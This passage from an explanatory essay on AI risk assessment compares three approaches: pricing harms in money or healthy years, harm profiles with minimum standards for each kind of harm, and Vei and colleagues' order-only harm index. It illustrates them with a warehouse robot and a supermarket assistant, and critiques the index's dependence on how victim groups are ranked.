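The choice of unit can reverse a ranking, so an assessor who reports the totals in only one unit has largely decided the comparison by choosing it. If the robot kills someone with 35 healthy years left, those 35 years are lost, while the spoiled food takes away no healthy years unless it makes people ill. In money, as calculated earlier, the spoiled food is the larger harm.

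A fatal accident typically shortens the victim's life by about 35 years, and a fatal cancer caused by radiation by about 15. The accident is therefore more than twice as bad when harm is measured in years of life lost, although each counts as one death. HSE notes that there are no agreed weights for such comparisons, including how much worse a child's death is than an elderly person's.

Pricing harms to rights and democracy raises a deeper problem. An assessor could ask voters how much they would pay to prevent voter suppression, but rich voters would offer more than poor ones. If asked how much money they would accept for their vote, many people would refuse to answer. Setting a price also implies that enough benefit elsewhere would make the suppression acceptable, which the UN Guiding Principles rule out. HSE reports a similar objection, that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever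 the balance of costs and benefits.

Supporters of pricing can correctly reply that a company that refuses to set a price still has to make comparisons. With a limited budget, it must choose between making a robot safer and checking a chatbot's answers about voting, and its spending implies a price whether or not anyone writes it down. But this doesn't help anyone find the right price. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour numerical estimates where possible, but describe damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as seemingly "inherently qualitative".

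Pricing is therefore most useful for deaths, injuries and financial losses, where economists have some evidence. An assessor can total those and list the unpriced harms beside the total, as long as nobody counts them as zero.

### A minimum standard for each kind of harm

A harm profile goes further and gives no total. The assessor reports each kind of harm in a measure that suits it and compares the result with a minimum standard for that kind of harm. A product has to meet every standard, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

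Radiation protection already does this for parts of the body. The 20-millisievert limit for workers applies to a weighted total over the whole body, in which skin counts for only 1%. A dose of 1,000 millisieverts to the skin would add 10 to the total, although it could do real damage. ICRP therefore sets a separate yearly limit of 500 millisieverts for workers' skin and 50 for the public's. A worker's exposure must meet both the skin limit and the whole-body limit.

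A profile of the robot and the assistant might look like this. The standards for deaths are HSE's, but those for money are invented for the example.

| Measure | Most harm allowed | Robot | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death to a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 (passes) | None (passes) |
| Yearly risk of death to the public | 1 in 10,000 | None (passes) | None (passes) |
| Yearly loss to any one customer | $100 | None (passes) | $5 (passes) |
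| Yearly loss to all customers | $50 million | None (passes) | $250 million (fails) |

The assistant fails, so the supermarkets have to fix it before using it again. The robot passes, but its maker still has to look for affordable ways to protect operators. These results don't mean that spoiled food is worse than a death. The profile also reports the loss to each customer, for readers who agree with Scanlon, and the total loss, for readers who agree with Norcross.

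Where measurement isn't possible, Caputo and colleagues suggest basing standards on tiers of scenarios instead of numbers. The full harmful scenario is the highest tier, and partial versions of it are lower ones. For a chatbot that answers questions about voting, the lowest tier might be scattered mistakes about polling hours, and the highest might be a court annulling an election because thousands of people had followed wrong instructions. The developer would commit in advance to a response for each tier, such as turning off election answers.

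A profile is less useful when several products fail. If the robot killed one operator in 500 and the company could fix only one product that month, the profile would show two failures without indicating which is worse. It also doesn't show improvement until a product passes. Cutting the assistant's losses from $250 million to $60 million would save customers $190 million a year, but the product would still fail.

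Separate standards still require someone to compare harms. Someone has to decide whether the public may lose $50 million or $500 million before a product fails the standard, and setting a strict standard for money but a lax one for privacy in effect gives money more weight. ICRP acknowledges that its limits rest partly on society's judgements, which may differ between countries. Caputo and colleagues say that who sets the levels for AI is an important political question, and that companies currently set them in the absence of regulation.

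These are real drawbacks, but a published standard at least lets outsiders see and dispute the judgement. An average of severity levels contains similar judgements, but readers may not realise it. A company can also use prices to choose between improvements once every product meets its standards.

### Ranking harms by order alone

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank kinds of harm without assuming how far apart the levels of severity are. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC database, from four weeks in March and April 2024. Each records a kind of harm and a group that suffered it.

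The method needs an order of severity. For their main analysis, Vei and colleagues ranked groups of victims from 1 (least severe) to 9 (most severe):

1. Artists and content creators
2. Subjects
3. Businesses
4. Investors
5. Workers
6. Users
7. Vulnerable groups
8. Government and the public sector
9. The general public

They describe this order as illustrative and invite others to substitute their own.

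They then draw a curve for each kind of harm. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of victims, counting from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of groups counted so far. Suppose there were three groups, and 20% of the victims of a kind of harm were workers (rank 1), 30% were users (rank 2) and 50% were members of the general public (rank 3). The curve would start at (0, 0), pass through (0.2, ⅓) and (0.5, ⅔), and end at (1, 1).

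The index is the area under the curve, which is 0.6 in this example. Although it comes from a curve like those that economists use to measure inequality, it works out to a simple formula:

index = (average rank of the victims − ½) ÷ number of groups

The average rank here is (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) = 2.3, and (2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

Political and economic harm had the highest index, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention.

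The result for political harm depends heavily on the order of the groups. Its index of 0.85 means that its victims had an average rank just above 8, close to the general public at 9. Ranking the public highest is therefore much of the reason that political harm scores highest. Vei and colleagues calculated the scores under every possible order, and political harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so their chosen order gives it almost the highest possible score. Reversing the order would put political harm last, at 0.15, and financial harm first.

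Vei and colleagues tested smaller changes by swapping neighbouring groups at random, up to five times. The ranking of harms barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. Political harm also still ranked first when they deleted 80% of the annotations. The ranking is therefore robust to missing data and minor disagreements about the order, but these tests don't cover a major disagreement, such as an assessor placing the general public near the bottom because each member usually loses little.

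"Concentration" is also a misleading name for the index. If every victim of some harm were a worker, the harm would be as concentrated as possible, with an average rank of 5 and an index of (5 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.5. A harm spread evenly over all nine groups would have the same average rank and therefore the same index.

Averaging the ranks brings back the problem the method was meant to avoid, because it treats the step from artists to subjects as equal to the step from government to the general public. Comparing the curves directly works better. If the curve for one kind of harm is never below the curve for another, the first kind ranks at least as high, however the groups are spaced.

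The index doesn't measure how many people suffered, because it uses only each group's share of a kind of harm. Ten times as many injuries with the same mix of victims would give the same score. Harm to human rights and civil liberties had the largest counts in the data, including 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but its index was only 0.67.

Ranking groups also leaves out how badly anyone was hurt. The dead warehouse worker is in group 5, so a set of such deaths would score 0.5. The supermarket customers are in group 9, so their $5 losses would score 0.94, as would losses of one cent each.

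Vei and colleagues show that the method can also use severity ratings of incidents, such as those in the MIT tracker, in place of groups. This is an improvement because the order then describes the harm rather than the victim. On the five-level scale, the robot's death (level 3) would score 0.5. The spoiled food would score 0.7 if counted as one loss of $250 million (level 4), but 0.1 if counted as 50 million separate losses (level 1), so the assessor would still have to add up the losses first.

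The method takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it works without reliable figures for the size of each harm. A regulator could use it to examine which kinds of harm tend to fall on the groups it most wants to protect, as long as it published how it ranked the groups and listed the number of incidents beside each score.

Each method suits a different decision:

| Method | What it needs | What it hides | Decision it suits |
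|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for workers and the public | The risk to the most exposed person in each group | How many people share a small risk | Whether anyone faces too much risk |
| FN curves | How often accidents of each size happen | Deaths that happen one at a time, and harm other than death | Whether to accept a chance of disaster |
| Money or healthy years | A count and a price for each harm | Who bears the harm, and anything without a price | Which safety measures to pay for |
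| Harm profile with minimum standards | A measure or scenario for each kind of harm, and a standard | Which of two failures is worse | Whether to release a product or keep it in use |
| Order-only index | Incident records and an agreed order of severity | The number of victims and, when it ranks groups, how badly each was hurt | Which kinds of harm to investigate first |
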